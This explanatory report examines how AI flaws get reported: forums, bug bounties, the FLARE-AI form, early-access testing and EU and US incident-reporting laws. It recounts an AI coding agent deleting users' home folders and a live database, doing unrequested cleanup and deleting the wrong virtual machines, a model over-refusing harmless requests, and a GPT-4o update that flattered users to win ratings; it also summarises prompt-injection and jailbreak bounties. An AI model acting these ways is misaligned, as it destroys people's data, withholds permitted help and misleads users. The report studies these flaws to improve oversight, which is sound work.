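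An OpenAI employee, signing as Tej, asked what the last instruction was before the deletions started, whether the commands had needed the user's approval, and whether there were any logs. The first user couldn't send logs from the app because the deletion had apparently destroyed them along with the chat history. As more reports came in, Tej escalated the thread, and staff later wrote that the team knew about the problem and was working on it.

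Even with this many reports, it was hard to say what was at fault. The first user blamed the Windows app rather than the model, because Codex had never deleted files inside other code editors. Others then reported losing files while using it that way. Most who mentioned their settings had given Codex full access, but one said that the default permissions were on. Among later posts in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one claimed that the deletions had spread to coworkers' devices. Another described a friend's Mac whose Documents folder had emptied in September, although the session log showed no command to delete it. The Mac's Trash had changed five seconds before the first session started, so this poster suspected the app.

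OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026. The next day Matt Shumer, a technology investor, posted on X that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. A blogger quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* said the post had 4.5 million views. Three days later a Brazilian developer, Bruno Lemos, posted that Sol had wiped a live database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said that Sol had finished his task correctly and then started a cleanup he hadn't asked for. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer Gizmodo's questions before the news site published a story about the complaints. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted Shumer to offer help.

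The software blogger Willison (2026) reproduced a public explanation that had appeared by July 16. In it, Sottiaux wrote that his team had looked into "a handful of reports". The deletions most often happened when a user had enabled full access and switched off both the sandbox (a walled-off area for running commands) and the automatic review of risky actions. The model would then try to reuse `$HOME`, the setting that stores the location of the user's personal folder, as the name of a temporary folder. It would delete the real personal folder instead, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

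The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI described such deletions as extremely rare and promised extra safeguards and a post-mortem. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (August 20, 2026) reported that Codex now checks what a command is about to delete before running it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* added that OpenAI told the model not to reuse settings like `$HOME` and trained it further against destructive behavior.

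### What publicity added

The explanation came six days after Shumer's post, while the March thread had already been open for four months. Publicity probably accounts for some of the difference, since the president of OpenAI can't write to everyone who files a ticket. But Shumer also had better evidence. His screenshot showed the command that deleted his files, while the first user in March had no logs left. His report also came a day after a major release, when OpenAI was presumably watching closely. The March deletions may also have had a different cause, which would have made them harder to explain regardless of publicity.

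OpenAI also didn't need X to learn that Sol could go too far. Ticong points out that the company had said in the model's system card, the document that describes its testing, that Sol could assume an action was allowed unless someone had explicitly forbidden it. In one internal case, a user had approved the removal of three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted three others instead. From the July reports, OpenAI learned more specifically how this tendency was destroying people's personal folders and under which settings.

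Publicity also warned other users, which a private ticket can't do. A public forum thread doesn't do it very well either, because few people search a support forum for serious problems before they've had one. One user who had lost 1.5 terabytes to Sol found the March thread only afterwards, and wrote, "I had no idea this had been going on for so long."

An airline is unlikely to report a problem publicly on X, as Shumer did. He was an individual with a large following and a dramatic screenshot, and the loss was his own. If the airline announced that its chatbot had been giving passengers the wrong deadlines, it would be inviting them to ask for refunds.

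Users can also get the attention of a company's leaders more privately, by writing to them. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) quotes the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as saying that the emails "got it on our radar". The people who wrote them were delighted with ChatGPT, so they had no reason to fill in a form about models that hadn't met their expectations.

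## Bug bounties and standard forms for reporting flaws

In a *bug bounty*, a company publishes rules on what counts as a flaw and pays outsiders who find one, whereas support desks and forums pay nothing for reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run bounties, a practice they adopted from software security. These programs mostly pay for faults in the software around a model, so an airline whose chat agent gives passengers the wrong fare deadline would almost certainly earn nothing by reporting it to any of the three companies.

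### How software companies handle a flaw

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a security researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company and keeps quiet until the company has had time to fix it. For example, she might change one digit in a web address on an airline's site, see another passenger's booking, and tell only the airline. The practice has been developing for about 30 years.

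OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) sets out the usual steps for faults in the company's own products. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its security team then tries to confirm the fault and judge its severity. Both sides keep the details confidential while OpenAI works on a fix, and then agree on when to publish. For some faults, OpenAI also assigns a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same fault.

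OpenAI doesn't assign identifiers to flaws in model behavior. Its policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and hallucinations (facts that a model makes up), and refers people to other channels. Most model flaws wouldn't qualify anyway, because OpenAI generally reserves identifiers for software that it distributes, and its main models run on its own servers. Two airlines that notice the same flaw in a GPT model therefore have no common identifier for it.

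### Why model behavior fits badly

The booking fault appears on every attempt until the airline fixes it, while the wrong fare deadline may appear once in 50 attempts. Longpre and colleagues point out that a model has no distinct "exploited" state that an investigator could check for. After the developer changes the model, people outside the company may be unable to reproduce the old behavior or even tell that the model has changed.

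A flaw in a model's behavior may also have no specific code to patch. The airline's programmers can fix the booking page by making it check who is asking, but no single line of code makes a language model misread a fare rule. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a similar distinction for misuse of its products: a security hole needs a fix, but the risk of abuse often comes from the feature itself, so the company can only add protections around it.

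Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied AI vendors' disclosure policies and found seven that excluded certain reports because they considered the "attack" expected model behavior. One was the travel company Skyscanner, which described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".

The same flaw often exists in several developers' models. A researcher who tells only Anthropic leaves OpenAI's customers exposed, but publishing the flaw also informs attackers, possibly before any developer has a defense. Software companies have the same problem with shared code. It's harder with AI because many products contain a model without the public knowing, as Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, so nobody has a full list of whom to warn.

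### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI opened a second bounty in March 2026 for harmful behavior that isn't a security vulnerability in the usual sense. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026), it covers:

- attacks in which an outsider's text, hidden in a web page for example, hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's data, provided that this works at least 50% of the time
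- other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, if the reporter can show plausible and material harm
- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' hidden reasoning
- ways around account controls, such as evading a ban

Jailbreaks are out of scope for the bounty. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company could take specific steps to fix them.

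OpenAI's rule that an attack must work at least 50% of the time spares its staff from investigating attacks they can't reproduce. But an attack that works only 1% of the time would still hijack 10,000 agents if the attacker could put the same text in front of a million. The rule is also hard to apply to attacks with success rates near 50%. If an attack works 60% of the time and an engineer tries it ten times, she has a 17% chance of seeing fewer than five successes and wrongly rejecting it. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of passing the same test.

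A user whose files Codex deleted might well have a claim under the second item, since Codex is OpenAI's own agent. The airline's position is weaker because the rules refer to "agentic OpenAI products", and a refund agent that the airline built on an OpenAI model is the airline's product.

OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with recommended fixes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In November 2026, the company raised the maximum for its older security bounty to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A skilled researcher who wants to earn money will probably look for security flaws in OpenAI's software before studying how its agents behave.

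OpenAI pays well for one kind of jailbreak. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biology safety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned this into a continuing private program and doubled the reward. For the original program, OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and vetted other applicants. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, which in the original program covered their prompts, the model's replies, their findings and all communications.

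Security researchers have long disliked bug bounties that require nondisclosure agreements. When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told TechTarget that "the best researchers refuse to sign NDAs" for pay that isn't guaranteed. She added that the public should hear about risks that OpenAI chooses not to fix. The case for secrecy is stronger in biology, where a published prompt might help someone make a weapon. But an agreement that covers all communications could also stop a tester from revealing that OpenAI had ignored a warning.

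### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic runs its public bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. Under the May 2026 rules, the bounty covers vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report to a separate email address with enough detail to replicate the problem.

Under the rules, whether something counts as a flaw can also depend on a setting. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run the altered files. Anthropic considers the user who turned the mode on responsible for this.

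Like OpenAI, Anthropic makes exceptions for dangerous jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics on a safeguard system it hadn't yet released. More recently, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its Fable 5 model, and drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors. The scale doesn't cover mistakes that don't help an attacker, such as an agent inventing fare rules.

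Google's AI bounty, which began in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 for attacks such as altering a victim's account through Search or the Gemini app, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that bonuses can raise this to $30,000. Google wants jailbreaks and alignment issues reported through the feedback tools inside its products, because it doesn't think a bounty suits problems with content. It says these reports should include the model, the context and other metadata. These tools, like ChatGPT's thumbs-down button, don't help an airline that calls the model from its own code.

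A reward could make a real difference to a deployer. Without one, the chance of a fix times its value has to exceed the cost of the report (*qB* > *C*). If the airline also has a chance *r* of receiving a reward *R*, the condition becomes

*qB* + *rR* > *C*.

In the earlier example of a $1,000 report, a 10% chance of a $7,500 reward would mean the fix has to be worth only $5,000 instead of $20,000. But *r* is close to zero for most misbehavior by a deployer's own agent.

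### Proposals to cover more than security

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a process like the one for software vulnerabilities, but for flaws in machine learning models generally. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial of the idea at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Participants received a document stating what the model was for and what was in scope. Their reports had to be statistically valid, so one odd reply wasn't enough. An independent panel settled disputes, but in the companies' bounties the developer makes the final decision on whether something is a flaw.

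*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals. Researchers should use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers should run disclosure programs with a broad scope and promise not to sue people who report in good faith. And there should be better infrastructure for passing reports to everyone a flaw affects. Longpre and Appel suggest a coordination center that would receive reports, forward them to developers, hosting services and app makers, and publish them after a delay. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how forwarding might work. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to those tagged for cybersecurity.

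### Twelve forms and five problems

Longpre and colleagues went on to build such a system, FLARE-AI. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems: four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and eight from incident databases, security coordinators and similar bodies. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, showing them early versions of the new form. Security researchers in the group tried it out by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. The study identified five problems:

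1. People can't find the right channel or learn what will happen to their report. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.
2. The scope is unclear, and each system sorts flaws and harms in its own way. Google, for instance, accepts three of its four categories of attack through prompts, yet SecurityWeek's summary of the program listed prompt injections as excluded.
3. The forms collect very different information. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Most have no separate fields for the model's version and access route.
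4. Recipients rarely pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. A conscientious reporter has to fill in one form after another.
5. Few systems advise people whose evidence may be illegal to possess, as with sexual images of children that a model has generated.

The researchers examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so a few details are out of date. OpenAI has since opened its safety bounty, and Anthropic has closed the disclosure program whose form they examined and moved reports to its bounty. But the new arrangements still split reports by type, so a reporter has to decide whether a problem is a security fault, a safety fault or merely bad content.

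### What a useful report contains

The standard report that Longpre and Appel propose identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists any policies it violates, and adds tags for setting priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they also ask how often the bad output appears. Developers who advised on FLARE-AI asked for the model's version, the access route, and a way to identify the session. Security coordinators wanted to know who else had received the report.

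For the airline's wrong deadline, a good report might look like this:

| Field | What the airline could write |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model name in its code |
| Access route | Its own chat agent, calling the model through Amazon Bedrock |
| Time and request ID | Copied from the airline's logs |
| What happened | The agent told a passenger she could change her ticket free until 24 hours before departure |
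| What should have happened | It should have said 48 hours, as the fare rules in its input did |
| Steps to reproduce | The system prompt, the fare rules and the question, with invented passenger details |
| Frequency | 12 wrong answers in 600 attempts |
| Harm so far | Passengers paid change fees they hadn't expected |
| Other recipients | AWS; nothing public yet |

It is easy to leave out how often an error occurs, but the frequency can keep a developer from dismissing a real flaw. Twelve errors in 600 attempts suggest a true rate of roughly 1% to 3.5%, so an engineer at Anthropic would know not to close the report after 20 tries without an error. The same details would help a researcher turn the report into a test.

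### Filling in the FLARE-AI form

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. A "yes" to the third stops the normal process, and the reporter is told how to contact the proper authorities. The other two answers classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The wrong deadline would be a real-world incident. A trick that makes the airline's agent refund anyone who claims to be an employee would be a vulnerability if nobody had used it yet.

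The reporter then identifies the system and can leave contact details. The form then shows only the questions that fit the type of report. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters choose the kind of harm before describing the flaw, because advisers thought the categories would help reporters describe it better. They rate the severity for individuals and for society separately. This matters for a fault like flattery, which may do little harm in one conversation but a lot across millions.

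At the end, the reporter can download the report without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI doesn't store it by default. If she wants to share it, the software suggests sending it to the model's developer when she has named the model, to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center for a security vulnerability, and to an incident database when harm has occurred. She chooses among dozens of organizations, and the software sends a machine-readable copy to each one she picks.

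This would save the airline's engineer a lot of typing, especially if she had found the same fault in Claude and Gemini. It is not yet known whether it would lead to more reports or faster fixes, because Longpre and colleagues leave measuring that to future work.

Longpre and colleagues also designed it with little input from companies in the airline's position. Their list of advisers has categories for developers, safety organizations, coordinators, incident databases, academics and bounty platforms, but none for deployers. Some advisers work for companies that also deploy other firms' models, but an adviser chosen to represent deployers might have raised different questions, such as how to describe a fault that depends on the deployer's own confidential prompt. They also leave for later the flaws a deployer is most likely to meet, which are those that pass from one company's system to another's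 through fine-tuning, shared training data or an API.

### The case against easier reporting

Developers may not want large numbers of reports. In October 2026, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software, which had paid up to $31,337, because of low-quality reports written by AI. Garland (2026) notes in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that many such reports describe vulnerabilities that don't exist. Google's other reward programs remain open. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every bounty submission and may close unproven AI-written reports.

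FLARE-AI could make this worse, because its form has only six compulsory fields and can send one report to dozens of organizations. Some security researchers who tried it worried about floods of near-identical reports and suggested software to detect them. But FLARE-AI offers no reward, so people have less reason to send junk in bulk. A deployer's report is also easier to check than a stranger's if it includes a request ID that the developer can look up.

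Sharing flaws widely could also help attackers. If a jailbreak works on five developers' models and only one has fixed it, every extra copy of the report could leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't keep one. They also plan to send technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. This reduces the risk, but each recipient still has to keep its own copy safe.

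There is no agreement even on who should be told about a flaw first. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US administration officials in June to share a report on how it had jailbroken Anthropic's Mythos model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Anthropic has since made Fable, the general-use version of Mythos, available again. If a company with such close ties to a developer takes its findings to the government, smaller deployers can hardly be expected to know whom to tell first.

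Researchers and deployers face different legal risks. A researcher may break a developer's terms of service just by testing, because the terms can forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. A *safe harbor* is a developer's promise not to take legal action against people who test and report in good faith. Anthropic's bounty includes one, but Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. The promise applies to vulnerability research under a policy that excludes model behavior, so someone who tests Claude for hallucinations can't be sure she is covered.

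The airline has more to fear from its passengers and regulators than from Anthropic, and no developer's safe harbor protects it from either group. A form's wording can add to the worry. FLARE-AI's designers changed a field called "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded like an admission of guilt. Some laws require certain reports whatever the risk to the reporter, but FLARE-AI doesn't prepare submissions for regulators.

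FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports, but the request ID that makes the airline's report easy to check also lets the developer find out which of its customers sent the request. If the airline removes the ID, the system prompt and the booking details, the report becomes much harder to investigate.

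## Early-access customers and trusted testers

In an *early-access program*, a developer gives selected customers or experts, often called trusted testers, an unreleased model in return for feedback. Few deployers are invited. If the airline had been, its engineer wouldn't have to search for the right form. The developer already knows who its testers are and what they are building, so their reports come with much of the context that other reports lack.

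### How a program runs

Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) follows four companies that tested Claude Opus 4.6 early: Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers; Shopify, an online retail platform; and bolt.new and Lovable, which both build apps from users' descriptions. They got the model only days before everyone else, and in that time had to find out what it did well, where it failed, and whether they could offer it to their own users on launch day.

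Harvey had experienced lawyers try the model on legal tasks and also ran its own benchmark, on which the model scored 90.2%. Lovable's engineers ran benchmarks too, then built apps to get a feel for the model. Staff at bolt.new sensibly kept their first impressions from one another, because several reports of the same oddity are better evidence when people noticed it independently.

Other testers get more time. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch of GPT-5.5 that the Bank of New York had been testing the model for weeks. In May 2025, Google announced in *Gemini 2.5* that trusted testers would get Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode for hard problems, before its wide release. Google released it to subscribers about ten weeks later.

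Developers publish little about how they choose testers, but an OpenAI job advertisement, *ChatGPT For Work*, gives some idea. OpenAI wanted a manager to set criteria for selecting customers, collect their feedback, and recommend whether a feature was ready to launch. The manager would also ensure that customers in different industries took part. The job concerned ChatGPT's business features, such as administrators' controls, so OpenAI may handle new models differently.

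Google has separate early-access routes for individuals and businesses. According to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*, Google wants "power users" to test the Gemini app and asks applicants about their profession and their experience with rival assistants. Businesses could request early API access through a form in Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

It is even less clear what testers sign. Anthropic doesn't mention a contract in its account. Google has a program that gives customers of Workspace, its office software, early access to Gemini features under their existing terms of service. When Google renamed the program in July 2026, it told these customers in *Gemini Alpha is now Gemini Beta* (2026) that they didn't need to sign anything again. An unreleased model is more sensitive than a new office software feature, so its testers presumably promise to keep quiet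 until launch, as participants in OpenAI's biology bounty do.

Anthropic says that testers' assessments "directly shape" the version it releases, but it doesn't explain who weighs a tester's complaint against the model's test scores or whether a complaint can stop a launch.

### Other people with early access

Like customers, outside red-teamers see a model early, but they attack it to find out how it fails. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists them separately from the "nearly 200 trusted early-access partners" who gave feedback on real uses. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access, in addition to its work with red-teamers and with government institutes in the US and UK.

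Some programs exist mainly to control who gets a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models so that they can strengthen their defenses. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to "a small group of trusted testers", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A deployer in that group has permission to use something risky, which is different from being asked to look for its faults.

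The preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 mixed these purposes. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order that month had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to around 20 approved organizations, which it didn't name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said its new safeguards might block or delay legitimate work and asked these partners to help reduce this before the wider release.

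Sam Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes", but The Next Web (2026) reported that the changes came during the company's talks with officials, so his statement isn't evidence that customers' comments changed the model.

### What early testers offer

Reporting a problem is more worthwhile during early access. Testers have already set time aside, so another report takes little extra effort, and a fix is more likely because the developer can still change the model before launch. Testers may also have direct contact with the developer's staff. Paulo Arruda, an engineer at Shopify, told Anthropic, "When we identify issues or patterns, Anthropic listens and iterates."

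Testers can also compare models on their own work. One developer at bolt.new had a bug that the previous Claude model had failed to fix in more than five attempts, and Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try. The same method can show that a new model is worse. If the airline gives an old and a new model the same prompt, fare rules and question many times, and only the new one gets the deadline wrong, the airline has good evidence that the change of model is responsible, without first having to rule out its booking tool and other possible causes.

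Testers' reports are also valuable because they come before release. If a tester finds a serious fault, the developer can delay the launch. After release, the fault reaches every deployer who has switched to the new model.

Deep Think is probably the best-documented case of tester feedback changing a release. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* states that the released version "incorporates feedback from early trusted testers" and that testers' feedback was one measure of its improvement since May. But Google also credits research breakthroughs and doesn't specify which comments led to which changes. The new version also refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, which is the sort of fault that deployers complain about. Perhaps the testers didn't run into it, or Google decided to release the model anyway.

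Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 doesn't give an example either. Nobody outside these companies can trace a customer's comment to a change in the model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described in unusual detail a release that went ahead despite testers' doubts. The testers were its own employees, but a developer would have to weigh a customer's doubts against the same kinds of evidence.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but also fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

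OpenAI's training method is part of the explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but a weighted sum shows how an extra signal can change the result:

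*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂,

where *r*₁ is the score from the main signal, *r*₂ is the score from users' ratings, and the *w*s are their weights. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest reply wins. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main signal still favors honesty.

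OpenAI believes something like this happened. In its longer account, it concluded that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It blamed the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also reports that, according to OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some of the flattery may therefore have come from that message.

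Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behavior:

- Its standard tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update.
- Some of the employees who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off.

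The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. In these tests, OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people into clicking thumbs-up would do well in such a test.

The employees gave vague comments. They hadn't been asked to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good scores, and it chose to launch. By Sunday, April 27, it could tell from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

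Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the people who had tried the model. OpenAI came to much the same view and called the launch "the wrong call". But the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that strange models are common during development and that working out what is off about them can be very hard. Employees' sense that something is off is also a weak reason to stop an update if they have it about half of all good updates. OpenAI hasn't published how often they have it about models that turn out to be fine.

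### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could give direct feedback before a release.

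OpenAI quotes "alpha testers" in its launch post for GPT-5.5. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted use inside the company. OpenAI also tests whether the model encourages users under 18 to rely on it emotionally. It introduced the stricter internal controls less because of flattery than because of Astra's hacking abilities and an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

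These changes mostly strengthen OpenAI's own testing. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI did not promise customers a say in whether a model launches, so it is hard to know whether it would give a bank's vague unease more weight today than it gave the employees' unease then.

### Who gets invited, and what they test

Outside customers might not have caught the flattery either. A software company mostly checks whether the code works, and a law firm checks whether the analysis is sound. Flattery does more harm to someone asking for advice about a marriage or an illness, and OpenAI admitted it hadn't paid enough attention to people who used ChatGPT for such advice.

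The testers quoted by OpenAI and Anthropic mostly write software, build spreadsheets, analyze documents or do research. Anthropic says they give the model their hardest problems. This helps show what a new model can do, but it can miss errors in routine tasks, such as stating a fare deadline, which an airline's AI agent has to get right thousands of times. A test that lasts a few days will also miss harm that takes weeks to appear, such as a passenger's unexpected change fee.

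Even a large group can miss a fault if the developer doesn't choose its members at random. Suppose a fault affects one deployer in 100. A random group of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one affected deployer (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), while a group of 20 has only an 18% chance. But if the fault appears only in airline booking systems and the developer invites no airlines, the chance is zero no matter how many software companies it invites.

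Approved partners may also be unusually careful. GPT-5.6 Sol was in preview for 13 days, but Matt Shumer's report of deleted files came only after the model's public release. Such deletions happened most often when Codex's protections were switched off. A company with a strict security department is less likely to let its engineers switch them off, so it is less likely to discover the deletions.

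Testers can also welcome behavior that would worry someone else. Arruda asked Opus 4.6 to move one item into another menu, and it added many details that he hadn't requested. He was delighted that it had "anticipated my next ask". Joey Kudish, by contrast, complained about GPT-5.6 Sol doing cleanup he hadn't asked for. A developer who asks only whether testers are happy could easily record Arruda's case as a success and miss the model's tendency to go beyond its instructions.

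Many testers have reasons to stay on good terms with the developer. Early access gives them a head start on competitors, and they'll want to be invited again. NVIDIA, whose engineers tried GPT-5.5 early, also makes the chips that OpenAI trained the model on. These incentives don't necessarily lead testers to hide faults in private. A company about to offer a model to its own customers needs to know where it fails, and the Bank of New York was also testing models from OpenAI's rivals, so it could compare them and switch to another developer.

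If early testers have to keep their findings confidential, other deployers can't check whether the developer fixed the faults those testers reported. An airline deciding whether to switch models, for example, would gain a lot from a list of the reported faults that the developer didn't fix. Developers still have good reasons to ask for confidentiality, since rivals would like to know about an unfinished model and some of its faults may be fixed before launch.

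The early-access feedback that developers publish is mostly praise. Part of the job that OpenAI advertised was to help turn what the company learned from early access into "positioning", or how it presents a product to buyers. Its launch post for GPT-5.5 quotes an NVIDIA engineer who compared losing access to the model to having a limb amputated. Anthropic concedes that "not all of the feedback was glowing" for Opus 4.6, but doesn't describe any faults that its testers found. OpenAI had nearly 200 partners to choose from, so it could have filled its GPT-5.5 post with compliments even if half of them had complained.

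## Legal duties to report to the developer or to a regulator

Feedback buttons, bounties and early-access programs all rely on people choosing to report. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some reports about AI, but only for serious events. Most of these laws require a developer to inform a government. None requires an airline to tell anyone that its chat agent gives passengers the wrong fare deadline.

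| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer tells the system's provider, then the authorities | Immediately | No, December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | System's provider tells national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Disputed, but probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developer of a very capable model tells the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes |
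| California, SB 53 | Developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer tells a new state office | 72 hours | No, January 2027 |

### What the AI Act will ask of deployers

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list covers systems that rank job applicants but not chatbots that explain fares. Suppose the airline uses a ranking system to hire cabin crew.

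According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the airline would have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and pass relevant information to the provider. If the airline had reason to think the system posed a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using the system. If it identified a serious incident, it would have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

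The Act, as quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance, defines a *serious incident* as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a system marked down every female applicant, that would probably count as a serious incident because it would breach discrimination law.

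Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authorities as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that might obscure the cause, so an engineer who would normally start by rewriting the prompt would have to wait.

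If the deployer can't reach the provider, the deployer takes over the duty to report. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it hasn't answered within 24 hours.

### The provider may not be the model's developer

The Act defines a system's provider as the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). If a software firm builds the applicant-ranking system on Claude and sells it under its own brand, that firm is the system's provider, and Anthropic is the provider only of the model inside it.

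When the system goes wrong, the airline must tell the software firm, which must tell the authorities. Neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell Anthropic. If the airline built the system itself, it is both deployer and provider, so it has no separate provider to inform. It must still report to the authorities, but it doesn't have to tell Anthropic.

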